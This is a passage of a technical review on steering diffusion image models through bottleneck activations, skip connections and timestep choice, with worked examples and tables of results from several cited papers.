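Sixteen people with a background in computer vision rated the directions to determine how many were meaningful. Two of them rated each direction, and were to accept it only if its effect on the eight example images was smooth, easy to interpret, and the same in all eight.

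| Images | Directions trained | Reconstructor accuracy | Average rating (1 = interpretable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 32 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Anime faces | 128 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Dogs | 256 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Celebrity faces | 256 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

People could interpret fewer of the directions when the reconstructor was better at telling them apart. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues deliberately trained more directions than they expected the data to contain, and many of the surplus ones mix several attributes. Still, it shows that directions can be distinct without being meaningful. Judging by the face ratings, roughly 70 of the 256 directions are usable, and someone has to go through all 256 to find them.

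### Comparing images with and without the attribute

If labelled examples are available, none of this searching is necessary. Haas and colleagues take n images with the attribute and n without it, and average the differences between their activations:

v_t = (1/n) Σ (h_t,i⁺ − h_t,i⁻)

Here h_t,i⁺ is the activation for the i-th image with the attribute, and h_t,i⁻ is the activation for the i-th image without it. Features that are equally common in both groups, such as a particular hair colour or lighting, cancel in the average.

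The labels can come from software. Haas and colleagues generated faces, scored them with a 40-attribute classifier and a head-pose estimator, and used the highest and lowest scorers as the two groups. For smiling, the direction became stable after a few labelled examples. When they applied the same subtraction to the starting noise x_T, they needed more than 200 examples for a similar result.

Real photographs work too. One dataset shows 100 people with a neutral face and with several expressions at different intensities. Haas and colleagues ran DDIM inversion on these photographs, recorded the bottleneck activations, and subtracted the neutral ones from those for the strongest expressions. The resulting vectors gave generated faces the same expressions. This is an especially clean comparison, since the same people appear in both groups and their identities cancel. (Another option is to train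 a linear classifier on the activations and use its weights as the direction.)

With a text-to-image model, a researcher can simply ask for the examples. Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, have Stable Diffusion generate images from a prompt that includes the concept, for example "a photo of a female face". Call this prompt y⁺. They then add noise to the images and have the frozen model estimate that noise, but with a prompt y⁻ that leaves the concept out: "a photo of a face". The U-Net also adds a vector c at its bottleneck, and c is the only thing that training can change. The objective is

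c* = argmin_c Σ ‖n − ε(x_t⁺, t, y⁻, c)‖²

where x_t⁺ is the noisy version of an image made with y⁺, n is the noise in it, and the sum runs over images and timesteps. This is the loss that trained the diffusion model in the first place. The prompt y⁻ doesn't mention that the face is a woman's, so the model estimates the noise slightly less well than it could. A vector c that supplies the missing information lowers the error.

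Li and colleagues learn one vector for all timesteps, because Kwon and colleagues had found that the offsets for an attribute are roughly alike across timesteps. They add the vector at every step of ordinary sampling, so the injection is symmetric. In one application, they generate pictures for the prompt "doctor", which normally gives mostly men, and add a "male" or "female" vector with equal probability. They report that a vector learned with the prompt "person" also works with "doctor" and "manager".

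Li and colleagues also wanted a vector that suppresses nudity. The opposite of nudity is hard to put into a prompt, since one would have to list every kind of clothing. They therefore generated the training images from "a gorgeous person" with "sexual" as a negative prompt, which the sampler steers away from. They left out the negative prompt when learning the vector c, so c had to represent whatever the negative prompt had changed. Learning a "sexual" vector and subtracting it worked less well, so subtracting a direction isn't always a good way to get its opposite, even though it was for smiles.

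This method needs only a pair of prompts, and it relies on what the model has already learned instead of a classifier and a separate CLIP loss. This reliance is also its weakness, because c will pick up anything that the generated images have in common and y⁻ doesn't specify. If the model tends to draw women young and with long hair, the "female" vector will probably include youth and long hair, since nothing in the objective singles out being female. The method also can't learn a concept that the model can't draw from a prompt.

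### Reducing side effects

Labelled groups have the same problem. If people with glasses are older on average in the training data, subtracting the averages gives a vector that adds glasses and years. Haas and colleagues remove the unwanted part by projection. With v₁ for the glasses direction and v₂ for the age direction, the corrected direction is

v = v₁ − (⟨v₁, v₂⟩ / ‖v₂‖²) v₂

The formula subtracts the part of v₁ that lies along v₂ and keeps the part perpendicular to it.

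Suppose the bottleneck held only two numbers. Faces with glasses average (5, 4) and faces without them average (2, 3), so the glasses direction is (3, 1). Old faces average (4, 4) and young ones (3, 3), so the age direction is (1, 1). The inner product of the two directions is 3 + 1 = 4, and the squared length of the age direction is 2. The formula subtracts 4/2 = 2 times the age direction from the glasses direction and leaves (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the age direction. The new vector has length 1.41, down from 3.16, so the edit may need a larger γ.

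To remove several attributes at once from an original direction v₀, Haas and colleagues put the attributes' directions into the columns of a matrix V and compute v = [I − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ]v₀. Subtracting the unwanted directions one after another would work only if they were perpendicular to each other.

They tested this with the CLIP scores described earlier. Each cell gives the change in the score before and after projection:

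| Vector added | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.03 |
| Glasses | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.68 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.36 |
| Age | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.16 | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Gender | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
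| Hat | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.02 | 0.66 → 0.02 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

Projection reduces the average unintended change in the table from 0.36 to 0.12, while the average intended change falls only from 0.48 to 0.41. It reduces the glasses vector's effect on age from 0.68 to 0.13 and slightly increases its effect on glasses.

But some side effects remain. The smile vector still moves the glasses score by 0.20, nearly as much as it moves the smile score. The age vector's effect on the glasses score hardly changes. The glasses vector's effect on the hat score rises from 0.14 to 0.36, almost as much as its effect on the glasses score.

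One reason could be that moving perpendicular to the age direction can still change how old a face looks. In the two-number example, suppose the decoder draws wrinkles and grey hair according to the first number alone. The second number could still be higher for old faces in the training data, in which case the age direction would still be (1, 1). Moving along (1, −1) would then make the face older, because it raises the first number.

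*CASL* splits the activations into finer parts before looking for a direction. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set, ideally with one concept per feature. At each of the 64 bottleneck positions, the autoencoder turns 512 numbers into 65,536 features, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original 512. (The main text gives the figure of 65,536, but the expansion factor in the appendix would make it 16,384.) Training takes about six hours on one A100 graphics card.

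The features are unlabeled. To connect them to a concept, *CASL* trains a linear map from features to an offset, using 1,000 real images and essentially the CLIP loss of Kwon and colleagues. Training takes a few minutes per concept. The edit then uses only the feature with the largest weights in the map.

The edit multiplies the feature's current value by a chosen strength and by the map's weights for that feature. Its direction is therefore the same at every position, but its size depends on how active the feature already is, and it does nothing where the feature is zero. This may keep the changes local. It also means that a single feature can strengthen what the network already represents at a position but can't introduce something new there.

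The comparison with Asyrp used 32 faces for each of five attributes. The main score divides the average change in the intended attribute by the average change in the others. For smiling, it was 4.47 with the sparse feature and 3.20 with Asyrp. For the other four attributes, the sparse feature led by only 0.12 to 0.42, less than the reported spreads of 0.6 to 1.3, so 32 images are too few to distinguish the methods reliably. The evidence that the sparse feature better preserves identity is stronger. For smiling, both methods reached a CLIP score of 0.192, but the edited faces' similarity to the originals, measured by a face-recognition network, was 0.57 with the sparse feature and 0.24 with Asyrp. The gap was similar for beards, where the CLIP scores were nearly equal.

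It is less clear whether one feature contains the concept of smiling. A linear classifier using only this feature identifies smiling faces with 67 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With the top 16 features, accuracy rises to 99 percent. But editing with more than one feature makes the edit less precise, especially at higher strengths. The single feature seems to capture one distinct part of smiling, while the rest seems to be spread over features that also represent other things.

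*FLUID*, the anonymisation method, relies on its loss to preserve age, gender and expression. It starts with a small random offset and adjusts it for a single photograph, using three loss terms. The first falls as a face-recognition network places the old and new faces farther apart. The second rises if the estimates for 40 facial attributes change, and the third penalises changed pixels outside the face. The first term is e^(−D), where D is the distance between the two faces, so it flattens out as D grows. Once the faces differ enough, the other two terms dominate, and changing the face further reduces the loss very little.

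The optimised offset can enter the activation in the ordinary way, by addition, or through what *FLUID* calls a tangent edit, which turns the activation towards the offset and, like the rotation of Sun and colleagues, keeps its length. With the activation written as h and its direction as u = h/‖h‖, the edited activation is

‖h‖ (cos θ · u + sin θ · w)

where w comes from projecting the offset's direction so that it is perpendicular to u, and θ is the length of the offset, read as an angle in radians.

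On celebrity faces, addition changed the identity more than the tangent edit did, with a score of 0.845 against 0.802. The tangent edit kept the estimated gender more often (91 percent of faces against 88) and preserved the pose slightly better. The difference in gender doesn't seem to be only because the tangent edit was weaker. *FLUID* also reports results for addition at lower strengths, and at about the same change of identity, addition still kept the gender in only 87 or 88 percent of cases. Preserving the length therefore seems to give a small advantage.

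In a test, 25 students judged 38 percent of *FLUID*'s faces to be altered, the lowest rate among the anonymisation methods. The test used images that were among each method's best by an automatic quality score, so the average output would probably do worse. *FLUID* calls its method training-free because the diffusion model's weights stay fixed, but the optimisation starts again for every photograph.

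### Beyond aligned faces

Most of this evidence comes from face photographs cropped so that the eyes and mouth always sit in about the same place. The methods differ in how far anyone has taken them from there, and in what a researcher has to provide:

| Method | What it needs | Images tried |
|---|---|---|
| Offset network with CLIP loss | Two texts, 1,000 images | Faces, painted portraits, dogs, churches, bedrooms, ImageNet objects |
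| Principal components | Someone to name the results | Faces, churches, bedrooms |
| Jacobian directions | One image, someone to name the results | Faces, churches, bedrooms |
| Difference of means | Labelled images or a classifier | Faces |
| Offset network with reconstructor | Someone to name the results | Digits, anime faces, faces, dogs |
| Vector learned from generated images | Two prompts | Stable Diffusion images |
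| Sparse features with CLIP loss | Two texts, 1,000 images | Faces, dogs, churches |
| Identity offset | Face recogniser, attribute estimator, face outline | Faces |

Haas and colleagues ran both of their unlabelled methods on models trained on churches and bedrooms. The directions changed the images in various ways, but the effect of each one was harder to describe.

A likely reason is that the vector contains a separate set of 512 numbers for each of the 64 positions. In aligned faces, the same positions always cover the mouth, so a fixed vector can change the mouth in every image, but a church tower can be anywhere in the picture. The offset network of Kwon and colleagues is less tied to position, because it applies the same weights at every position and computes a new offset for each image. This may be why it could turn churches into temples and wooden houses. But it was also trained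 to match a text description, and that alone could explain the difference.

The results depend on the set of faces as well as on alignment. *FLUID* used a model trained on celebrity photographs. On a more varied collection of faces, the share that kept their estimated gender under addition fell from 88 to 80 percent, and the share that stayed in the same age group fell from 69 to 60 percent.

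## How skip connections carry information past the bottleneck

In the first step of a bottleneck edit, the skip connections still carry features of the unedited image to the decoder. This could explain why bottleneck edits usually change a face but not the background. Researchers have swapped, scaled and replaced activations in both the bottleneck and the skip connections, and their results support only part of this explanation.

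### Two paths to the decoder

The noise estimate can be written as

ε = F(h_t, s_t)

where F is the decoder, h_t is the bottleneck activation and s_t stands for all the skip features together. The encoder computes both h_t and s_t from the same noisy image x_t, so in an ordinary run they always belong together. Adding a vector gives

ε̃ = F(h_t + γv, s_t)

and only the first input has changed. (The Jacobian directions described earlier likewise take the derivative with respect to h_t alone.)

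The bottleneck receives no skip connection, but the decoder immediately concatenates the bottleneck's output with skip features. Every later layer therefore computes with a mixture of edited and unedited features.

In the face model, the highest-resolution skip features contain 8.4 million numbers (256×256×128), 256 times as many as the bottleneck. That count overstates how much information they hold, because many of the numbers are redundant. When Schaerf and colleagues plotted the 1,280 channels of one skip connection in Stable Diffusion as separate 16×16 pictures, over 90 percent showed the same shape, with only the intensities varied or inverted. How much a feature affects the image also depends on the decoder's weights.

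The sampler computes the predicted picture P_t by subtracting the estimated noise from x_t, so x_t contributes to P_t directly as well as through the U-Net. If the background stays the same after an edit to h_t, the skip connections, this subtraction, or both may have preserved it.

### One edit over two steps

A small linear example shows when an edit reaches the skips. Suppose one number describes how much a face smiles. The encoder copies it to the bottleneck (h) and to a skip connection (s), and the decoder predicts the smile in the clean picture as 0.6h + 0.4s. (The example predicts P_t instead of ε, but each determines the other.)

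A DDIM step moves the rescaled image y_t, used in the earlier calculation, a fraction 1 − r_{t−1}/r_t of the way towards P_t. At t = 500 in a 50-step run, this fraction is about a tenth. The smile starts at 2, and symmetric injection of the vector adds 1 to the bottleneck.

| | Smile in the noisy image | Bottleneck | Skip | Predicted smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, no vector | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
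| Step 1, with vector | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Step 2, with vector | 2.06 | 3.06 | 2.06 | 2.66 |
| Step 2, vector switched off | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.06 |

In step 1 the skip still holds the old value, so adding 1 at the bottleneck raises the prediction by only 0.6. The sampler then moves the image a tenth of the way towards the prediction, to 2.06. In step 2 the encoder copies 2.06 to both the bottleneck and the skip. The prediction is now 0.66 above the original: 0.6 comes from adding the vector again, 0.036 from the change in the image passing through the bottleneck, and 0.024 from the same change passing through the skip.

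After ten such steps, the smile in the image and the value in the skip have both reached 2.6. Switching the vector off then would leave the edit in place, because the skip connection now carries it too. With decoder weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the same vector would bring the smile to only 2.1. If the bottleneck weight were zero, the vector would have no effect at any strength.

A real decoder is nonlinear and may remove part of the change as noise. But in any U-Net the edit reaches the bottleneck first, then the image, then the skips. Asyrp keeps this order because both of its passes take the same x_t as input and so have the same skip features. It moves the image farther in each step, however, so the edit should reach a useful size in the skips sooner.

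### Swapping the bottleneck activations

Haas and colleagues generated two faces, then swapped their bottleneck activations h_t at every timestep. Each run kept its own starting noise and the fresh noise added during denoising. High-level features such as gender moved to the other image, but the backgrounds did not. The bottleneck activations therefore do not specify the whole image, although this demonstration uses only one pair of faces.

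Jeong, Kwon and Uh tried a similar replacement in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*. They inverted two real photographs, then sampled from the starting noise of the first while inserting the second's h_t under the Asyrp rule. The resulting images showed the person from the second photograph with the background and colours of the first, but were badly distorted.

They developed a gentler way to mix the activations, then showed 50 people the results and asked which photograph each attribute came from. The table shows the share of answers that named the photograph whose h_t was mixed in.

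| Attribute | Came from the photograph that supplied h_t |
|---|---|
| Glasses | 94.37% |
| Jaw line | 75.33% |
| Nose | 71.94% |
| Expression | 63.27% |
| Eyes | 56.43% |
| Make-up | 9.30% |
| Skin colour | 5.85% |
| Hair colour | 4.26% |

The bottleneck seems to supply mainly shape, and colour seems to come from elsewhere. The percentages probably understate the bottleneck's share, because the standard settings weight the inserted activation at only 0.3 and include a correction that favours the other photograph.

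A bottleneck vector can evidently change skin colour, even though mixing in another person's h_t rarely brings their skin colour along. Kwon and colleagues trained a "tanned" offset at the same layer, and it reached a directional CLIP similarity of 0.991 on 100 faces. A swap shows the effect of ordinary differences in h_t, while an optimised offset can push the activation in a direction that swaps between two people would seldom produce.

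The content transferred with h_t also depends on the training images. Jeong and colleagues found that for churches, the bottleneck supplied the building's rough shape. For bedrooms, it supplied the layout of the room, including the position of the bed, so the bottleneck can sometimes affect the surroundings too.

### Keeping the bottleneck compatible with the skips

To explain the distortion, Jeong and colleagues compared the length of h_t with the length of the skip features it is combined with in the decoder. When both came from the same run, their lengths were correlated across images, mostly above 0.3 and more strongly near the start of sampling. The correlation was about zero when h_t came from one image and the skip features from another. Replacing h_t therefore gives the decoder inputs whose lengths no longer match as they did during training.

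Their solution is to rescale the inserted activation to the length of h_t, call the result h′_t, and then rotate h_t part of the way towards it:

h̃_t = [sin((1 − γ)φ) h_t + sin(γφ) h′_t] / sin φ

φ is the angle between the two activations, and γ is now the fraction of the rotation applied, from 0 to 1, instead of the strength of an added vector. This method is called spherical interpolation, or Slerp. The result has the same length as h_t, so its correlation with the skips is unchanged. Linear interpolation would give a shorter result. For example, 0.7 of one activation plus 0.3 of another of equal length at right angles to it has only 76 percent of the original length.

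The comparison used 5,000 pairs of faces. Identity similarity measures how closely the result resembles the person whose h_t was inserted, and style difference measures how much the result differs from the other photograph in colour and texture.

| Way of combining the activations | FID (lower is better) | Identity similarity | Style difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 49.94 | 0.358 | 0.0415 |
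| Straight-line mixture | 36.89 | 0.404 | 0.0318 |
| Slerp | 32.09 | 0.439 | 0.0310 |

Slerp is better on all three measures, but why is less certain. A correlation of 0.3 means that the length of the skip features accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in the length of h_t. Slerp may also help by keeping h_t within its usual range of lengths, whether or not that length matches the skip features. The tangent edit in *FLUID* preserves the length of h_t for this simpler reason and also gave a small advantage.

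Even with the right length, the edited h_t still meets skip features computed from an unedited image. Jeong and colleagues address this with what they call latent calibration. They first compute the noise estimate ε̃ with the mixed activation, then shift the noisy image by approximately

dx_t = (ω − 1) √(1 − ᾱ_t) (ε̃ − ε)

and take an ordinary denoising step from the shifted image. The encoder then computes both h_t and the skip features from an image that already contains part of the change. In terms of the linear example, the edit reaches the skip in the same step instead of the next one, at the cost of another pass through the network.

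The parameter ω sets how much of the original to keep. At ω = 1 there is no shift, so the injection has no effect, and when ω is near zero the result is close to the uncalibrated one. The standard setting is 0.3. In example images, calibration restored the make-up and hair colour of the original photograph while keeping the injected face shape. The method doesn't require a second photograph, so it could in principle work with steering vectors too.

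### Editing at other layers

Kwon and colleagues also tested whether the bottleneck was the best place for their offset. They trained the same small offset network at the other layers, tuned the loss weights for each layer, and compared the resulting smiles. The layers are numbered from the input, and the bottleneck is layer 8.

| Layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Almost no visible change |
| 7 | The intended change, but good settings were hard to find |
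| 8 (bottleneck) | The best results |
| 9 | The intended change, but good settings were hard to find |
| 10 onwards | Severe artifacts |

The evidence consists of example images from the training data. Still, the differences are large enough that better settings alone probably wouldn't reverse the order.

These results don't fully support the idea that skip connections limit edits. If unedited skip connections were the main obstacle, the encoder should be a good place to add the vector, because an offset added there also changes the deeper features computed from it, and most of the later skip connections would carry the edit. But layers 1 to 6 were the least responsive.

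A better explanation may be how much of the image each position covers, since the offset network works on one position at a time. At the bottleneck, a position covers 32×32 pixels and can represent much of a mouth. In the first layers, a position covers only a few pixels, which look about the same on a smiling face and a serious one. Late decoder layers are close to the output, so an offset there changes local texture, similar to a direct shift of ε.

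Jeong and colleagues also found that the bottleneck worked best when they inserted another image's activations. Inserting them at other layers produced artifacts and lost the injected content. Inserting the matching skip features as well did not solve the problem, so a mismatch with the skip features cannot be the only cause.

### Changing the balance between the paths

A researcher can scale the two paths so that one contributes more, rather than editing either. In *FreeU*, Si, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this in Stable Diffusion by multiplying the decoder's own features (the "backbone") by a factor b and the skip features by a factor s, just before the network concatenates them. Raising b improved the images noticeably, while changing s made almost no difference.

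Si and colleagues also used the Fourier transform to split the features into low frequencies, which describe layout and smooth colour, and high frequencies, which describe edges, fine texture and noise. The skip features contained much more high-frequency content than the backbone features. Raising the backbone scaling factor b reduced the high frequencies in the finished image. They concluded from this that the backbone does most of the denoising, while the skips mainly add fine detail, which can make the decoder rely less on the backbone's information about what the picture shows.

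Multiplying the whole backbone by b made textures too smooth, so the final method is more selective. It scales only half the channels, and the factor varies with position:

α = 1 + (b − 1) · (x̄ − min x̄) / (max x̄ − min x̄)

where x̄ is the average of the backbone's channels at a position. With b = 1.4, the position with the highest average gets a factor of 1.4, the one with the lowest gets 1, and the rest fall between. For the skips, the method shrinks only the low frequencies, which also counteracts the smoothing. It needs no training and adds only a few lines of code.

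In one study, 35 participants compared images made from the same prompt and starting noise. FreeU received 85.34 percent of the votes for image quality and 85.88 percent for agreement with the prompt. These results show a clear preference for FreeU's images but don't establish why the method works.

Ma, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Skip-Tuning in Diffusion Sampling*, kept the backbone unchanged and scaled down the skip connections, multiplying each by a constant ρ. This constant is smallest at the deepest skip, next to the bottleneck, and usually rises in equal steps to 1 at the shallowest. The idea came from distilled models, which other researchers had trained to generate images in very few steps. The ratio of the skip features' norm to that of the decoder features they joined averaged 0.446 in the original model, compared with 0.433 and 0.404 in two distilled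 versions.

The table shows the effect on FID for a model that works directly on 64×64 pixels (EDM), for a latent diffusion model, and for a transformer that also has long skip connections (UViT). The last two generate 256×256 images.

| Model | Sampling steps | ρ at the deepest skip | FID without scaling | FID with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 9 | 0.68 | 5.88 | 2.92 |
| EDM | 19 | 0.82 | 2.60 | 1.75 |
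| EDM | 39 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 1.57 |
| Latent diffusion | 5 | 0.83 | 12.97 | 11.29 |
| Latent diffusion | 10 | 0.95 | 4.91 | 4.67 |
| Latent diffusion | 20 | 0.994 | 4.25 | 4.13 |
| UViT | 50 | 0.82 | 2.32 | 2.21 |

Scaling the skips clearly matters in the pixel model. This is compatible with the finding that s makes almost no difference in Stable Diffusion, which is a latent diffusion model. The table's latent diffusion row also shows small gains at 10 and 20 steps, which would be hard to see by eye.

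The decoder may still rely on the skips even if scaling them has little effect. Ma and colleagues note that a normalisation layer often comes right after the concatenation, so their scaling acts mainly through a shortcut inside each block. Normalisation can cancel much of a uniform change in scale while keeping the pattern of the features. Multiplying a skip by 0.8 is therefore very different from giving the decoder another image's skip features.

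Ma and colleagues also question the frequency explanation. With ρ = 0.8, FID in the pixel model fell from 3.64 to 1.88, but the average pixel error in the network's predictions of clean images rose slightly, from 0.5238 to 0.5253. The error also rose in all four frequency bands they measured. It fell only when they used image-recognition networks to compare the images. With CLIP, for example, it fell from 12.64 to 12.46.

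This counts against the idea that weaker skips help by making the network better at estimating particular frequencies, but it doesn't refute the finding that skip features contain a lot of high-frequency detail. FID uses the features of an image-recognition network, so part of the improvement may come from matching such features. Recall, which measures how much of the real images' variety the samples cover, fell slightly from 0.639 to 0.625, while the other quality scores improved.

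Changing the balance also changes the sampling path. Li and Bai (2026), in *F-scheduler*, found FreeU ineffective with fewer than ten steps. They attribute this to larger movements at the beginning of the run, and their example trajectories are consistent with that explanation. A six-step run has too few steps to correct an overlong one, as a longer run can. Their method applies FreeU only at a selected timestep where the movement is short, and uses a new schedule around it. They report a good FID for the combination, which doesn't isolate the contribution of the skip change.

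The obvious steering experiment would be to add a vector at the bottleneck while raising b or lowering ρ, so that the decoder gives the edited features more weight. None of these comparisons includes a steering vector, so it is unknown whether this would strengthen the edit or just change the image in other ways.

### Replacing the skips in Stable Diffusion

Schaerf and colleagues tested the skips more directly by replacing their contents. They generated image A from a prompt and stored its skip features at every step. They then generated image B from the same starting noise but a different prompt, overwriting B's features with A's in three of the twelve skip connections at a time. In the table, the connections are numbered outward from the bottleneck.

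| What they replaced | Effect on image B |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck activation | Almost invisible |
| Skips 1 to 3 | Limited |
| Skips 4 to 6 | A coherent blend of the two images |
| Skips 7 to 9 | Random distortions |
| Skips 10 to 12 | Similar to blending the raw pixels |

In the example, A shows an elephant and B shows a zebra. Replacing skip connections 4 to 6 produced an image with the elephant's outline and savannah setting but the zebra's stripes and colours. Skips 4 and 5 together determined the spatial structure. Skip 4 alone transferred only the structure of the foreground, and skip 5 alone had very little effect.

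This is nearly the opposite of the face experiments, where shape followed h_t and colour followed the starting noise. The skips can't all have the same role. The outermost ones seem to carry pixel-level detail, which fits the frequency measurements, while the ones on the 16×16 grid carry layout.

The bottleneck's almost invisible effect also needs careful interpretation. Stable Diffusion receives the prompt through cross-attention at many layers, so the decoder can still get information about a zebra after the bottleneck is overwritten. An unprompted face model has no such source of information. Jeong and colleagues transferred some content through Stable Diffusion's bottleneck using the Asyrp rule, which amplifies changes, but the transfer was less clear than in the face models.

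If swapping bottleneck activations has only a weak effect, that also doesn't imply that steering there will be weak. The gender vector of Li, Shen and colleagues works at the same bottleneck, but they optimised it for that effect, whereas the difference between two ordinary activations may be small in the directions that matter.

Skip replacement can itself become a form of activation addition. To control its strength, Schaerf and colleagues compute

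f = f_B + γ (f_A − f_B)

where f_A and f_B are the skip features of the two images. At γ = 1 this is full replacement, and at other values it adds a multiple of the difference, just as in steering at the bottleneck. The vector here comes from one particular image, so it transfers that image's layout. It isn't a general direction for an attribute.

On a set of images for style transfer, replacing skips 4 and 5 gave an LPIPS distance of 0.57 from the original picture and a CLIP score of 26.27 for agreement with the style prompt. Replacing only skip 4 gave 0.67 and 28.55, so adding skip 5 preserved more of the original but weakened the style. Artist, a competing method that controls other layers of the same kind of model, scored 0.62 and 28.33. Compared with Artist, replacing only skip 4 followed the prompt slightly better but changed the picture more.

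### Which edits the bottleneck can make

In face models, editing the bottleneck can change expression, age, gender, glasses and the shape of the face, and a trained offset there can change skin colour. Changes to the overall style or peripheral objects are rare, but Kwon and colleagues did turn photographs into portraits in the style of Modigliani and give churches red brick walls. Over enough steps, a change that starts at the bottleneck can also enter the skip connections, as in the linear example.

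The skip connections could plausibly cause the limitation, but so could other parts of the method. Kwon and colleagues' training loss includes a pixel penalty that discourages a smile offset from changing the background, and this penalty is weaker for most of their painting styles. x_t also enters P_t directly, so a background could survive even if the skip connections did not carry it.

The strongest evidence that skip connections carry information past the bottleneck comes from Stable Diffusion, where replacing them transfers the layout of one image to another. This shows that skip connections can determine spatial structure, but not that they stop a bottleneck vector from changing the style of a face photograph.

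A direct test would run the same bottleneck edit twice, once normally and once with every skip feature fixed at its value from the unedited run. If the skips preserve the background only until the edit reaches them, fixing them should weaken the edit and confine it more closely to the face. A second test could leave the bottleneck unchanged, insert skip features from a picture in the target style, and check whether the style changes. The experiments above each alter one path or the other, but none isolates the skips' role in a bottleneck edit this way.

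## What is still undecided at each denoising step

What a vector can change at a given timestep depends partly on which features of the picture are still open. Researchers have studied unsteered models to find out which features those are. Their tests measure three different properties of an attribute such as age:

- The attribute is readable at timestep t if a classifier can predict it from the network's activations there.
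- It is settled if it survives fresh noise: someone adds noise to a finished picture up to level t, denoises it again, and the new picture has the same attribute.
- It is changeable if an intervention that begins at t can still alter it.

An attribute can be settled and still changeable, or readable long before it is settled.

### Signal and noise at three timesteps

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the picture's share of the variance with the noise's share:

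SNR(t) = ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)

It equals 1/r_t², where r_t is the ratio of noise to picture used earlier to add up the effect of a shift.

This one number doesn't show the large difference between coarse and fine patterns. Frequency means the number of cycles of a wave that fit across the picture. The noise has the same power at every frequency, but photographs have much more power at low frequencies (roughly proportional to 1/f²), so noise hides the fine detail first. For a 256×256 picture with pixel values between −1 and 1 and a typical standard deviation of 0.5, picture and noise have equal power at about 22√SNR cycles. The table applies this estimate to the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues.

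| Timestep | ᾱ_t | SNR | r_t | Highest frequency above the noise | Width of one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 25.5 | Below 1 cycle | Wider than the picture |
| 500 | 0.079 | 0.085 | 3.4 | 6 cycles | 40 pixels |
| 200 | 0.66 | 1.9 | 0.72 | 31 cycles | 8 pixels |

At t = 800, no single wave stands out from the noise, but the average brightness does. Averaging over 65,536 pixels reduces the noise to about 0.004, while two pictures that differ by 0.3 in average brightness still differ by 0.012 in their noisy versions. By t = 500, patterns about the size of an eye stand out. At t = 200, most of the visible structure is present.

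These limits are rough because an edge combines many frequencies in a regular pattern, and a network may detect it even when the noise is stronger than any single frequency. The numbers also don't carry over to Stable Diffusion, because it adds noise to a compressed latent and uses a different schedule.

When an edit produces a given shift Δε, P_t changes in proportion to the same ratio, r_t, so the change is about 35 times as large at t = 800 as at t = 200.

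### Coarse, content and clean-up stages

*Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) divides the noise levels into three stages by signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The timesteps below correspond to those SNR boundaries under the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues.

| Stage | SNR | Timesteps | What survives noising and denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Below 0.01 | 1,000 to 675 | Overall colours |
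| Content | 0.01 to 1 | 675 to 260 | Recognisable content |
| Clean-up | Above 1 | 260 to 0 | Nearly everything visible |

One of their tests used no denoising network. They added noise to two copies of the same face photograph and to a photograph of someone else, then measured the LPIPS distances between the noisy versions, averaging over 200 such triplets. With little noise, the two copies were close to each other and far from the other face, but with a lot of noise the two distances were about the same. Most of the change came between signal-to-noise ratios of 1 and 0.01. The test measures what can be read from the noisy image itself, not from the U-Net's activations.

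Choi and colleagues also ran the noising-and-denoising test with a trained model to see which features of an image are already settled at a given noise level. Images noised to an SNR below 0.01 had the original's colours but different content after denoising. Images noised only to an SNR above 1 looked the same as the originals. The evidence is a set of example images, and the boundaries are round powers of ten, so the stages are better treated as a rough guide than as sharp divisions.

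Content is still undecided during the coarse stage, so a content vector can take effect then too, although the stage names can mislead on this. It may even change the image more easily at that stage, because little in the noisy image conflicts with the edit.

Choi and colleagues used the stages to adjust training, giving less weight to the clean-up stage. FID improved from 7.86 to 6.92 on a set of varied faces and from 9.60 to 6.95 on birds. These gains fit the idea that visible content forms at higher noise, but they don't confirm where the boundaries between the stages lie. Reducing the clean-up stage's weight too far left noise in the generated images, so that stage also matters for quality.

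### Critical windows

A feature of the picture, such as its class, can get fixed within a range of noise levels much narrower than a whole stage. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) analyses these ranges, called critical windows, mathematically. If noising stops below a feature's window, denoising restores the feature, but if noising goes beyond the window, the feature can come back different.

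A one-dimensional example shows where such a window comes from. Suppose the data form two equal groups, centred at +10 and −10, each with variance 1. Noising moves the centres to ±10√ᾱ_t. The variance within each group stays at 1, because the data contribute ᾱ_t and the noise contributes 1 − ᾱ_t. At t = 500 the centres are at ±2.8 and the groups hardly overlap. At t = 800 they are at ±0.39 and the groups overlap heavily.

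Given a noisy number x_t, the probability that it came from A is

P(A | x_t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20√ᾱ_t x_t))

A perfect stochastic sampler sends x_t to A with exactly this probability. Averaging it over noisy numbers that came from A gives the chance that a member of A returns to A after noising and denoising. The last column of the table describes an intervention that starts from the noisy centre of A and, from that timestep on, runs a deterministic sampler that treats all data as belonging to B, much as if the prompt had changed.

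| Timestep | Noisy centre of A | Correct guesses of the group from x_t | Members of A that return to A | Result after switching to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.17 | 57% | 51% | −9.7 |
| 800 | 0.39 | 65% | 57% | −9.2 |
| 700 | 0.83 | 80% | 72% | −8.3 |
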